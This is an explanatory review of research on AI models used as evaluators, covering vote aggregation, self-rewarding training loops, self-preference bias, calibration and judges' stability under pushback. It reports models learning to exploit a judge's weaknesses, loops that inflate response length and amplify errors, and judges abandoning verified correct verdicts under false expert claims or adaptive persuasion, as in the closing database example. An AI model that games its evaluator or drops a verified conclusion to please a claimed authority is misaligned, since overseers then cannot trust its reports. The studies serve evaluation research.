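MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses repeated verdicts for a different purpose. Its judges look for faults in AI responses, such as flattery or mishandled signs of distress, and flag them for human analysts. Most flags were false alarms. A second model re-examined about 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations and confirmed only 6% of them.

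*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes three changes to 21 of these judges. A response now reaches the analysts' main queue only if every run in a panel of up to five flags it. The team also picked a judge model for each type of fault and rewrote the instructions to reserve a "fail" for clear, serious cases. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number that were real faults rose from 24 (0.6%) to 43 (49%).

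The panels probably contributed less than the rewritten instructions. In an early round, the team changed only the panel size on three judges, from one run to three, and flags fell by about 40%. About 60% of the flags remained, so most were repeatable. Five of the 21 judges still use a single run, including the one for reading level, which went from flagging 11.3% of the test cases to none. Rohlfs and colleagues also name the instructions as the main cause. A unanimous panel can only remove flags, so the 19 additional real faults must have come from the other changes or from how people checked the flags.

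The team checked the first set of flags with fixed rules and human review, and the second set entirely by hand. They also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, so precision on new cases may be lower.

Requiring unanimity raises the risk of missing real faults. If a judge detects a certain fault in 90% of runs, a panel of five flags it only 59% of the time. As a safeguard, the team wrote 570 severe cases, and the final judges caught all of them. These cases were deliberately obvious, so they don't show how many subtle faults the panels miss. Cases with split votes go on a separate list, which preserves some of the information lost in the yes-or-no result. The panels need few extra runs because the program stops at the first "pass", and most responses pass on the first run.

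### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Repeating a judge's verdict helps only to the extent that its errors vary between runs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% on LLMBar with one run, 47.5% with a vote of three and 48.2% with a vote of five. The rise from one run to five is about eight of 419 pairs.

The measured correlation between errors in repeated runs was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for several versions of MiniMax-M2, where 0 means that the runs err independently and 1 means that they always err together. If votes have a correlation of ρ, n votes carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twelve votes are worth about 1.05 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and about 1.4 at 0.7.

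Unlike other shared errors, position bias has a known source, the order of the responses. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the responses were swapped. Collecting every vote in one order would repeat that error, but collecting half in each order splits the votes when the verdict depends on position. In Dadkhahi and colleagues' tests, using both orders reduced the error on English-to-German translation from about 0.58 to 0.55, with 12 votes in either case.

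Different judges also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that its panel of nine models provided only 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes, and its best single judge did better than the panel. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) similarly found that a majority vote of five judges from different providers didn't beat the best one. More elaborate ways of combining scores don't remove these shared errors either, because pooling removes only what *JudgeMoE* (2026) calls the "idiosyncratic component" of the noise.

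The fitted vote model can't correct a shared error either. Dadkhahi and colleagues restrict β to positive values, so the model always gives the response with more votes a higher probability than the other response. It can change a win for that response into a tie, or a tie into a win, but it can never choose the response with fewer votes. If a judge picks the eleven-minute egg recipe in all 12 runs, the best possible result is a tie. On a benchmark like JudgeBench, where one response is always better, there are no ties to predict, so the rule simply picks the response with more votes.

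### What the labels contribute

The method needs few labels because it has only three parameters. When Dadkhahi and colleagues varied the number of labels from 20 to 200, the error fell quickly up to 60 or 80 labels and hardly changed after 100. Even with 20 labels, the method beat majority voting by a wide margin on the two tasks for which they report the comparison. On mathematics, its error was about 0.30, compared with 0.398 for majority voting.

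The labels used to fit the method's parameters have to come from a suitable task. Parameters fitted on Chinese-to-English translation worked almost as well for English to German, but on the six RewardBench 2 tasks they raised the error by 0.14 to 0.20 compared with parameters fitted on the task itself. On each of the six, that increase was larger than the method's advantage over a 12-run majority vote. A developer who can't label examples from the new task is therefore safer using the majority vote.

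Changing the judge's prompt or model probably requires new labels as well, since both affect how often the judge calls ties. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to one judge's underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and investigators found that the responses had not got worse. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that each additional judge or larger panel uses labels that the developer also needs for fitting and testing. With 100 labels, a developer might fit the vote model on 60 and use the other 40 to check whether it beats a majority vote, although a test that small would detect only a large difference.

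## Self-rewarding models: labels that train the next judge

The fitted vote model corrects labels from a fixed judge, but in self-rewarding training the judge keeps changing, because one language model writes responses, judges them, trains on its own labels and then judges again. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposed this to get around two limits. A reward model trained on human preferences may never judge better than people do, and a fixed reward model can't improve while the main model trains.

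### The training loop

In each round, the current model writes several responses to each request and then scores them as a judge. A program pairs a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one, and the model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a fixed reference model. The trained model then writes and judges the responses in the next round.

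Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B for three rounds and reported that it got better at both following instructions and judging. The final version beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares responses to 805 everyday requests.

### How an error feeds itself

Suppose a model recommends eleven minutes for a runny yolk in 30% of its responses and six minutes in the other 70%. When it judges pairs of these answers, one of each kind, it prefers the eleven-minute one in 60 of every 100 comparisons. Those 60 labels are wrong, and DPO trains on them along with the 40 correct ones.

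If q is the share of labels that favour the eleven-minute recipe, and training continues until the model fits the labels, the odds of writing that recipe are multiplied by

(q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

where β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. With q = 0.6 and β = 1, the odds grow by half in each round. The table gives the share of responses that recommend eleven minutes, first for a judge that is wrong in 60% of comparisons every time, then for one whose error rate grows from 60% to 65% and 70%. A growing error rate is plausible because the same weights do the writing and the judging.

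| After round | Constant error rate | Growing error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 59% | 74% |

The right recipe also appears in fewer comparisons. If the model writes two responses per request, both are wrong 9% of the time at the start and 54% of the time after three rounds with a growing error rate. When both are wrong, no label can favour the right recipe. Experiments often set β to 0.1, which would multiply the odds by about 58 in a single round if training ran until the model fitted the labels, but in practice training stops much earlier.

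The loop can also amplify a correct belief. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model, so training favours responses that are already likely. A model would move further towards its likeliest initial answer, whether that was six minutes or eleven.

### Judging the judgements

Yuan and colleagues' loop trains the model on its preferences between responses, but not on how well it judged them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that if the judge stagnates while the responses improve, its feedback stops helping and the model learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

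*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore gives the model a third role, judging its own judgements. DPO then trains it on preferred and rejected judgements as well as responses. The model itself decides which judgement is better, whereas ReflectRM, which also trains on pairs of analyses, uses a human preference to decide.

The table gives the judge's agreement with people on a test set from Open Assistant, a collection of human-rated conversations. Both methods also included a control on response length.

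| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Judging the judgements helped, but with both methods agreement peaked in the second round and stayed lower afterwards. A second measure, which treats ties differently, follows the same pattern. Meanwhile, the self-rewarding model's responses kept scoring slightly better, rising from 7.91 to 8.03 out of 10 on MT-Bench between the first and fourth rounds, so a developer who tracked only response quality would have missed the judge's decline.

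*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the model's opinion of its own judgements with a consistency test. The model writes four responses and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. Each response earns a reward based on its share of wins. Each judgement earns +1 if the response it preferred ranks above the other in the overall results, and −1 if that response ranks below.

Ou and colleagues also reran the older methods on Qwen3-8B. The figures below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length.

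| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4% |
| Self-rewarding | 51.3% |
| Meta-rewarding | 54.7% |
| SERL without the reward for judging | 54.5% |
| SERL | 59.9% |

The reward for judging accounts for 5.4 of SERL's 7.5 points. Ou and colleagues left out the supervised training on human-written examples that normally comes first, so that no method received outside information. This put the older methods at a disadvantage.

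A judge that always prefers the longer response would earn the full reward for consistency, so SERL needs separate protection against known biases. It compares only responses of similar length and gives shorter winners a larger reward. Without this length control, the average summary grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000. When Ou and colleagues stopped swapping the order of the responses, the judge began to prefer the second one, and the win rate fell to 54.0%.

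### Two preferences inside one model

A model trained with DPO has an implicit preference between two responses, separate from its written verdict. This preference favors the response whose log-probability has risen more relative to the reference model. Suppose the log-probability of the six-minute recipe is 6 higher than in the reference model, and that of the eleven-minute recipe is 2 lower. With β = 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × (6 + 2) = 0.8, which implies a 69% preference for the six-minute recipe. If the same model's written verdict favors the eleven-minute recipe, the two signals conflict.

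Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the ordinary loop on Mistral-7B and found such conflicts on about half of all pairs, about as often as two random guesses would disagree. On new data, the rate rose slightly over three rounds, from 49.5% to 52.5%.

It was nearly as high on pairs the model had just trained on. For those pairs, the implied preference mostly repeats the previous round's labels, so a conflict usually means that the current judge's verdict differs from the previous judge's label. The written verdict was also unreliable from the start. On RewardBench, it was right only about 50% of the time for the basic model and 60% for the version tuned to follow instructions.

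Their method, SCIR, runs DPO only on pairs where the two signals agree. When one signal is more than 70% confident, a second loss pulls the other towards it and rewards confident predictions. To reduce position bias and sensitivity to wording, SCIR averages the judge's probabilities over two prompts and both orders.

The next table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the basic Mistral-7B.

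| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scores | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Implied preference | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Separate reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| SCIR | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

The ordinary loop, which uses written scores, produced no net improvement. On the instruction-tuned model, the length-corrected win rate peaked at 26.7% in the first round and then fell to 24.0%. The uncorrected win rate rose from 16% to 28%, but the average response also grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The judge seems to have favored longer responses, and each round of training then gave it longer ones to score.

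Checking for conflicts explains only part of SCIR's lead. When Zhou and colleagues reran the third round without the rule that skips conflicting pairs, the win rate fell from 24.9% to 22.4%. When they removed the second loss instead, it fell to 22.7%. Both versions still improved on the second round's 18.5%. SCIR also compares responses in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time as the ordinary loop does, and relabels the pairs with the latest model throughout training.

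Agreement between the two signals is useful evidence if their errors differ. If each is right 60% of the time and they err independently, they agree on 52% of pairs and are right on 69% of those. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every pair and are right on 60%. Training them to agree could therefore make their agreement weaker evidence. This doesn't seem to have happened on the instruction-tuned model, since accuracy on the agreed pairs rose with each round of SCIR but fell in the ordinary loop. Over more rounds, the two signals could still come to make the same errors.

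### Tasks with checkable answers

Another way to keep a changing judge accurate is to train it on tasks where a program can check the answer. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2, an open-weight model it released in 2025. For open-ended requests, a critic based on the same model compared K2's responses against written criteria, and its preferences supplied the reward. During the same training, K2 worked on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and Moonshot used the results to keep updating the critic.

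If the critic prefers a wrong solution to a right one, the check exposes the error, however confident or consistent the critic was. That breaks the loop in the egg example, at least for questions a program can check. Moonshot assumes that a critic that gets better at judging mathematics also gets better at judging essays. K2's benchmark scores can't test this, because they also reflect the rest of its training. A direct test would be to train two copies of the model, one with a fixed critic and one with an updated critic, and compare both critics with human preferences on open-ended requests.

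### When a judge prefers its own answers

Judges often prefer their own answers to those of other models, which is called self-preference. This is sometimes justified, since a strong model's answers are often better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues separated justified preference from bias by using questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

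The models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three subjects. Their preference for their own answers was mostly justified. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its answer was correct 97% of the time in mathematics, 84% in general knowledge and 85% in programming.

A judge's preference for its own answer is harmful when that answer is wrong and the other is right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of such cases in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. These averages give equal weight to each of the seven opponents, including weak models that were seldom right when Qwen was wrong. Against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, the figures were 53% and 21%.

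Models showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The next table shows the rate, averaged over five pairs of models. The first two columns are for an ordinary model judging with and without a short analysis, and the third is for a version trained to reason at length, judging its own answers.

| Subject | No reasoning | Short analysis | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
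| Mathematics | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| General knowledge | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| Programming | 52% | 32% | 11% |

The smaller improvement in general knowledge makes sense, because reasoning can expose a calculation error but can't supply a missing fact. The third column doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since those models also wrote different answers and so made different mistakes.

In a self-rewarding loop, the model usually wrote both responses, so a preference for its own work can't determine which one wins. But a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it believes the answer is correct, and it would then choose the same answer whoever wrote it. This kind of error does carry over to the loop, where the model will both write the wrong answer and reward it.

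Newer models don't all favour themselves. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. They measured self-preference as how often a judge chose its own answer whichever order the two were shown in, minus how often it chose a given answer when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, by 31 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers by 23 points. Better models weren't reliably more neutral.

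The measure can't distinguish a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for the style they're written in. A judge that gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, and also writes with them, would be measured as biased even if it couldn't recognise its own work. The subtraction doesn't remove this effect, because it averages over answers by many other models.

Yang and colleagues also found that asking the judge to reason first sometimes raised the bias slightly. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, because their questions had right answers that reasoning could help find. When two answers are equally good, there is no error for reasoning to uncover. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average across the four models they tried by asking the judge to choose a winner on each of five criteria, including accuracy, depth and clarity, and then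 taking the majority.

### Growing overconfidence

Repeated self-improvement can also make a model's confidence less trustworthy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer multiple-choice questions, then criticise and revise their own answers over several rounds. The expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise with each round. By the fifth, the models' most confident answers were right less often than at the start.

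These experiments involved revising answers, not training a judge on its own labels, so they are indirect evidence about self-rewarding models. The models were also weak. Llama-2-7B's ECE stayed just below 0.7, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the other model, had a higher ECE. An ECE near 0.7 is possible only if a model is very confident and mostly wrong, which is rare for a strong judge.

Huang and colleagues then rescaled the models' confidence at different stages of revision. Rescaling once, after the last revision, gave the lowest ECE. Rescaling only before the first revision worked poorly, as did rescaling in every round. With Llama 2, both left the ECE higher than revision without rescaling. The abstract recommends rescaling in every round, but the paper's results and conclusion contradict this. An early correction probably fails because each revision changes how confidence relates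 to accuracy, and retraining a judge can do the same.

### Learning to predict an outside judge

A model can also learn to assess its own answers from another model's scores. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write an answer and then predict the scores, from 0 to 9, that GPT-5.4 would give it for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

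The training alternates between two phases. In the first, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers and accurate predictions:

reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (1 − average error / 9)²

Quality is GPT-5.4's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. In the second phase, a program replaces the model's predictions with GPT-5.4's actual scores, and the model trains only on those score tokens. This improves the predictions without directly training the model to write differently. Zhang and colleagues repeated the two phases 15 times on the same 160 examples.

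They call the squared term in the formula "calibration", but it measures agreement between two sets of scores and isn't comparable with ECE. On a held-out set, this agreement rose from 0.63 before training to 0.73 afterwards, which corresponds roughly to the average error falling from 1.8 points to 1.3. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone on about 5,000 examples reached 0.68. The predictions also agreed more with two judges not used in training, rising from 0.59 to 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.65 to 0.71 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

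Zhang and colleagues conclude that the base model could already assess itself and only needed help to express its assessment. As evidence, they note that before training, the model's five most likely predictions included GPT-5.4's score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But the 50% figure comes from choosing five of the ten scores at random. Judges give some scores much more often than others, so a model that always listed the five most common scores would also beat 50%. A comparison with that strategy would show how well the base model could judge the quality of a particular answer.

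All the evaluators in this study are language models, so the study shows that a small model can learn to predict larger models' scores. If the larger models all overrate polished but empty answers, a small model that predicts their scores more accurately would overrate those answers too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they trained each version only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

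### Does calibration stop bias from spreading?

*Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu, 2026) tests whether better use of a judge's confidence limits the spread of its biases. An agent chooses among 11 strategies for answering a task, and a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline strategy. The judge's feedback changes only how often the agent picks each strategy, not the language model itself.

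Under the ordinary rule, a win multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.08 and a loss multiplies it by 0.96. Because wins count for more than losses, a strategy tends to gain weight if it wins more than about a third of its comparisons. Under the calibrated rule, the judge states a probability c that the answer is better, and the weight changes by

0.08 × (2c − 1)

A near-tie therefore has almost no effect, much like a soft label close to one half. About 31% of the judge's probabilities were between 0.4 and 0.6. The program also adjusts each probability using the ten most recent verdicts.

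Liu measured how much training on one kind of task affected the agent's later choices on another. The agent trained on text tasks and then on written descriptions of visual tasks, or the reverse. Liu compared its final weights with those of an agent that had trained only on the second kind. In the table, a higher number means the earlier training had a larger effect. The middle column uses equal steps for wins and losses.

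| Order of training | Ordinary rule | Equal steps | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, then visual | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Visual, then text | 1.58 | 1.02 | 0.81 |

The calibrated rule reduced the carry-over by 20% and 49%, but did not remove it. Compared with equal steps for wins and losses, the reductions were 14% and 21%, so much of the 49% reduction came from no longer favouring wins. The averages cover only five runs, and the paper is inconsistent about which models were used. The abstract names DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, while the description of the experiment names DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o.

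The rules also differ in step size, which is separate from calibration. Each of the 11 weights starts at about 0.09. A win adds about 0.007 under the ordinary rule, while a fully confident verdict adds 0.08 under the calibrated rule. Larger steps in the second stage of training overwrite more of what the agent learned in the first, which could by itself lower the carry-over. To isolate the effect of confidence, Liu would need to multiply the weights under both rules and match the average step size.

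Low carry-over also doesn't rule out bias. A judge that confidently favours long answers in both kinds of task would push the agent towards the same long-winded strategies each time. Earlier training would then make little difference to the comparison, because the agent would have reached those strategies anyway.

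## Jagged Judges: what happens when a judge is pressed to reconsider

Many self-calibration methods assume that a model can find faults in its own work on review. Researchers have disputed this since at least 2023, when Jie Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They argued that earlier successes had depended on outside help, because a program checked the model's answers against the correct ones and asked for a revision only when the model was wrong. Without that help, revision mostly lowered accuracy. The first section's example of GPT-4 losing accuracy through self-correction comes from their experiments.

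### Correction without new information

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, counted corrections and new errors separately. They sorted answers from several models into right and wrong, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise both groups with two methods. In one, Claude checked an answer without outside sources, and in the other, it looked up evidence.

| Question set | Claude's first-answer accuracy | Own knowledge: corrected | Own knowledge: spoiled | With evidence: corrected | With evidence: spoiled |
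|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | 30.7% | 5.5% |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 49.3% | 4.3% |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | 51.3% | 4.5% |

Across all three sets, Claude corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong when it had no outside resources. With outside resources, it corrected 47.1% of wrong answers and made 4.5% of right ones wrong. Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction fixes errors effectively and does little damage.

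According to the revision formula, Claude's accuracy on GPQA, where it is usually wrong at first, would rise by about 19 percentage points whether it revised from its own knowledge or looked up evidence. On AQUA and HotpotQA, revising from its own knowledge would add only 0.2 points, while looking up evidence would add 5.7 and 2.0 points respectively. These estimates assume that Claude treats its own answers as it treated the mixture of answers in the test, but a model may find its own mistakes harder to spot.

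Another comparison in the paper supports the same conclusion. Reflexion, a method in which a model writes notes on its mistakes and tries again, was designed to use outside tools. Averaged over several models, it lowered accuracy by 18.8 points on school mathematics and 11.2 points on HotpotQA without tools. With tools, it raised accuracy by 3.4 and 7.2 points.

Both sides of the dispute therefore have some support. A model can correct errors without new information, but a strong model gains little from reconsidering. In all these experiments the model was free to keep its answer. A judge may face more pressure, for example when the writer of a rejected response appeals.

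### Nine judges under challenge

In *Jagged Judges*, Zhao, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested what judges do when somebody questions their verdicts. The judges were nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and they assessed one item at a time instead of comparing two responses. They decided whether a response was safe, whether a text was toxic, whether an AI had written it, or whether a reply to a political question hedged or refused. Each judge gave its verdict both as a choice of two labels and as a score from 1 to 5, which made 14 tasks in all. A verdict counted as changed if the judge switched labels or, in most cases, moved its score by at least two points.

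The researchers first measured how often verdicts changed without any challenge. They repeated the same prompt, added meaningless characters to it, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these tests, each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts. Simply repeating the prompt changed 1.1% of verdicts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning.

The scripted challenges ranged from mild doubt to a false claim that several reviewers disagreed with the judge. In a further test, another model read the conversation and adapted its arguments to the judge's replies. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the original after one turn and after ten.

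| Challenge | Two labels, 1 turn | Two labels, 10 turns | Scores, 1 turn | Scores, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Claimed expert opinion | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Claimed agreement among reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Adaptive arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The paper's headline figures are that judges change 25–71% of their verdicts under scripted challenge and 62–91% under adaptive arguments. The scripted range covers only the strongest challenge on two-label tasks, with toxicity at the low end and detection of AI-written text at the high end. The adaptive range is higher than the averages in the table because it counts an item as changed if any one of three persuading models succeeded.

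Of these challenges, mild doubt is the closest to an ordinary reflection prompt, because it gives the judge no new argument. One turn of mild doubt changed 14% of the two-label verdicts, compared with about 5.5% for exact repetition, and it moved almost no scores by two points or more. The other challenges are harsher than a typical reflection step, and Zhao and colleagues note that most judges in use today give one verdict and are never challenged. Unlike CAMEL, the judges tested had no training in when to revise.

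### Do challenges pick out errors?

Five of the six datasets have reference labels, so the researchers could count how many changes made a verdict worse. Under the scripted challenges, 56–63% of changes moved away from the right label, and under adaptive arguments 70% did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the judges' tendency to give in "consistently overpower[s] an accurate reassessment".

Drawing that conclusion requires knowing the judges' initial accuracy, which the paper does not report. If a judge is right 70% of the time and changes verdicts at random, 70% of its changes will be harmful. If only 60% of the changes made by a judge with the same accuracy were harmful, that judge would be more likely to change a wrong verdict than a right one.

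Let a be the initial accuracy, h the harmful share of changes, c the share of wrong verdicts that change and m the share of right verdicts that change. For two-label verdicts,

c / m = a(1 − h) / ((1 − a)h)

The table applies this to a harmful share of 60%.

| Initial accuracy | How often wrong verdicts change, relative to right ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 times |
| 60% | equally often |
| 70% | 1.6 times |
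| 80% | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 6 times |

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts and 70 are right. After a challenge it changes 20, of which 12 were right and 8 were wrong. That is 17% of its right verdicts and 27% of its wrong ones, so the judge was somewhat more likely to change a wrong verdict than a right one, but its accuracy still falls from 70% to 66%.

In that case, a developer could use the challenge as a test and ignore the new verdict. The 20 verdicts that changed were originally 60% accurate, and the 80 that held were 72.5% accurate. The difference is too small to justify discarding every verdict that changed, but it could help decide which verdicts a person should check first. If the judges' initial accuracy was only 60%, this benefit disappears, because right and wrong verdicts then changed at the same rate.

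The paper also overstates how uniform the harm is. Out of 60 combinations of dataset, verdict format and challenge, three had a statistically significant majority of corrections. Zhao and colleagues write that challenging a judge lowered its accuracy in the other 57. But the effect in those combinations could be harmful or close to neutral, and each combination used only 100 items per judge.

### Hard items and disputed labels

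For most datasets, Zhao and colleagues chose borderline items, which makes judges look less steady than they would on ordinary material. For one safety dataset, they repeated the two-label test with 100 items drawn at random. Under scripted challenge, the judges changed 12–20% of their verdicts on these items, compared with 18–29% on the borderline ones. Adaptive arguments worked equally well on both sets.

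The choice of hard items also affects how to read the harmful share. A judge that is right on 90% of ordinary items may be right on 60% of borderline ones. Random changes to its verdicts on the borderline items would produce a harmful share of 60%. On the ordinary items, the same share would show that the judge was much more likely to change a wrong verdict than a right one.

Some of the reference labels are open to dispute. On the same safety dataset, the false claim of agreement among reviewers changed 26.6% of two-label verdicts when all the human annotators had agreed, and 37.0% when they had split two to one. If a judge moves towards the minority view on a split item, Jagged Judges counts its label as worse, even though a third of the annotators held that view. People may also change their minds about such items when they face the same arguments. The experiment has no human comparison,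 so it can't show whether judges give in more easily than people.

The verdict format affects the direction of the changes. On the four safety and toxicity datasets, 49–61% of changed two-label verdicts became stricter, compared with only 22–37% of changed scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a score can drift gradually while a label has to switch all at once. The starting verdicts may also matter, because when a judge first calls most items safe, most of the verdicts it could change can only become stricter. In either case, a training set built from revised verdicts could become stricter or more lenient depending on whether the judge gives labels or scores.

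### Steady when repeated, unsteady when challenged

Consistency over repeated runs poorly predicted whether a judge would keep its verdicts when challenged. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts in the unchallenged tests, about 2%, but kept only 51% on average across all the challenges. Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed the most verdicts in the unchallenged tests but kept 81% under challenge, more than any other judge.

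Grok-4.1 Reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 79–81% of their verdicts when challenged, while the other six judges kept 42–70%. Those three were also the only judges that reasoned before answering. Zhao and colleagues ran each model in its default configuration, which meant no reasoning for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the low scores of those models may not apply when a developer turns reasoning on.

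Most of these comparisons mix the effect of reasoning with differences between companies. The two versions of Grok-4.1 offer a closer comparison. The reasoning version kept 81% of its verdicts and the non-reasoning version kept 65%, though keeping a verdict is useful only when the verdict is right. A model that reasons may hold its verdicts more often because it can test an objection before it replies, and its repeated runs may be less alike because its reasoning varies. Nobody has yet tested this by switching reasoning on and off in all nine models.

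Agreement among the nine judges predicted which items would prove unstable better than a single judge's consistency over repeated runs did. The more judges agreed on an item at the start, the less often its verdicts changed later. The average rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.59, compared with 0.42 for a single judge's consistency. These correlations measure how well each method predicts instability, not errors.

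Some developers have a judge argue against its own verdict, and the results vary by model. Adaptive arguments from Claude Opus 4.6 changed 70% of its own verdicts and 47% of those by other companies' models. Arguments from Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed 19% of its own verdicts and 36% of those by other companies' models.

### A false opinion and a judge with tools

In most of these tests the judge had only the text, so it could weigh an objection but not investigate it. A judge with tools can investigate, for example by running the code an AI agent wrote, querying the database the agent changed, or opening the pages it cited. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), from the University of Utah and Amazon, asked whether such a judge favors its own findings over someone else's opinion.

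Four judges assessed whether agents had completed their tasks, which included database changes, file management, web research and software repair. Automatic checks supplied the right answers. Each judge assessed every task three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. The researchers then repeated the assessment with one added sentence in the instructions, which claimed that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's.

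The next table adds up the results for all five datasets, about 980 tasks per judge.

| Judge | Accuracy without the opinion | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Harmful share of changes | Accuracy with the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 66% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 49% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 57% | 67.8% |
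| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62% | 62.8% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" of correct verdicts overturned matches Opus 4.7's average when each dataset counts equally. Some individual results were worse, such as on database tasks, where Qwen3-235B abandoned 36 of its 47 correct verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 abandoned only 3% of its correct verdicts on software repair, but it was judging its own work there.

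These figures include the initial accuracy and separate counts for right and wrong verdicts, which *Jagged Judges* lacks. The harmful shares are in a similar range, from 49% to 66%. All four are below the judge's initial accuracy, so every judge was more likely to change a wrong verdict than a right one, about 1.5 times as likely for GPT-OSS-120B and 3 times for Sonnet 4.6. Three of the four still became less accurate. The same thing may have happened under the scripted challenges at Meta, though the tasks and judges differ too much to be sure.

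Since the added opinion always contradicted the judge, it was right whenever the judge was wrong. Over all the tasks it was right only 24–30% of the time, far less often than a competent reviewer would be. Real opinions would sometimes agree with the judge, and would more often be right when they disagreed.

The harmful share is also the accuracy a reviewer must exceed for the opinion to help, if the reviewer's errors are independent of the judge's and agreement leaves a verdict unchanged. That threshold is 66% for Opus 4.7 and 49% for Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would raise Opus 4.7's accuracy from 76% to about 83%. Opus 4.7 lost accuracy because it trusted an opinion that was usually wrong, not because listening to an expert is a fault in itself.

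Brown and colleagues also tried a much weaker remark, in which the writer admitted to only skimming the work. It overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the remark claiming expertise. Part of that 8% may be ordinary variation between runs. A second set of three runs with no added sentence would show how much.

### Abandoning a verified conclusion

One task required an agent to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the false opinion, the judge ran several queries, found all 200 records in order and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the opinion, it ran similar queries and again found strong evidence of success, but wrote that it would defer to the expert and failed the work with 70% confidence.

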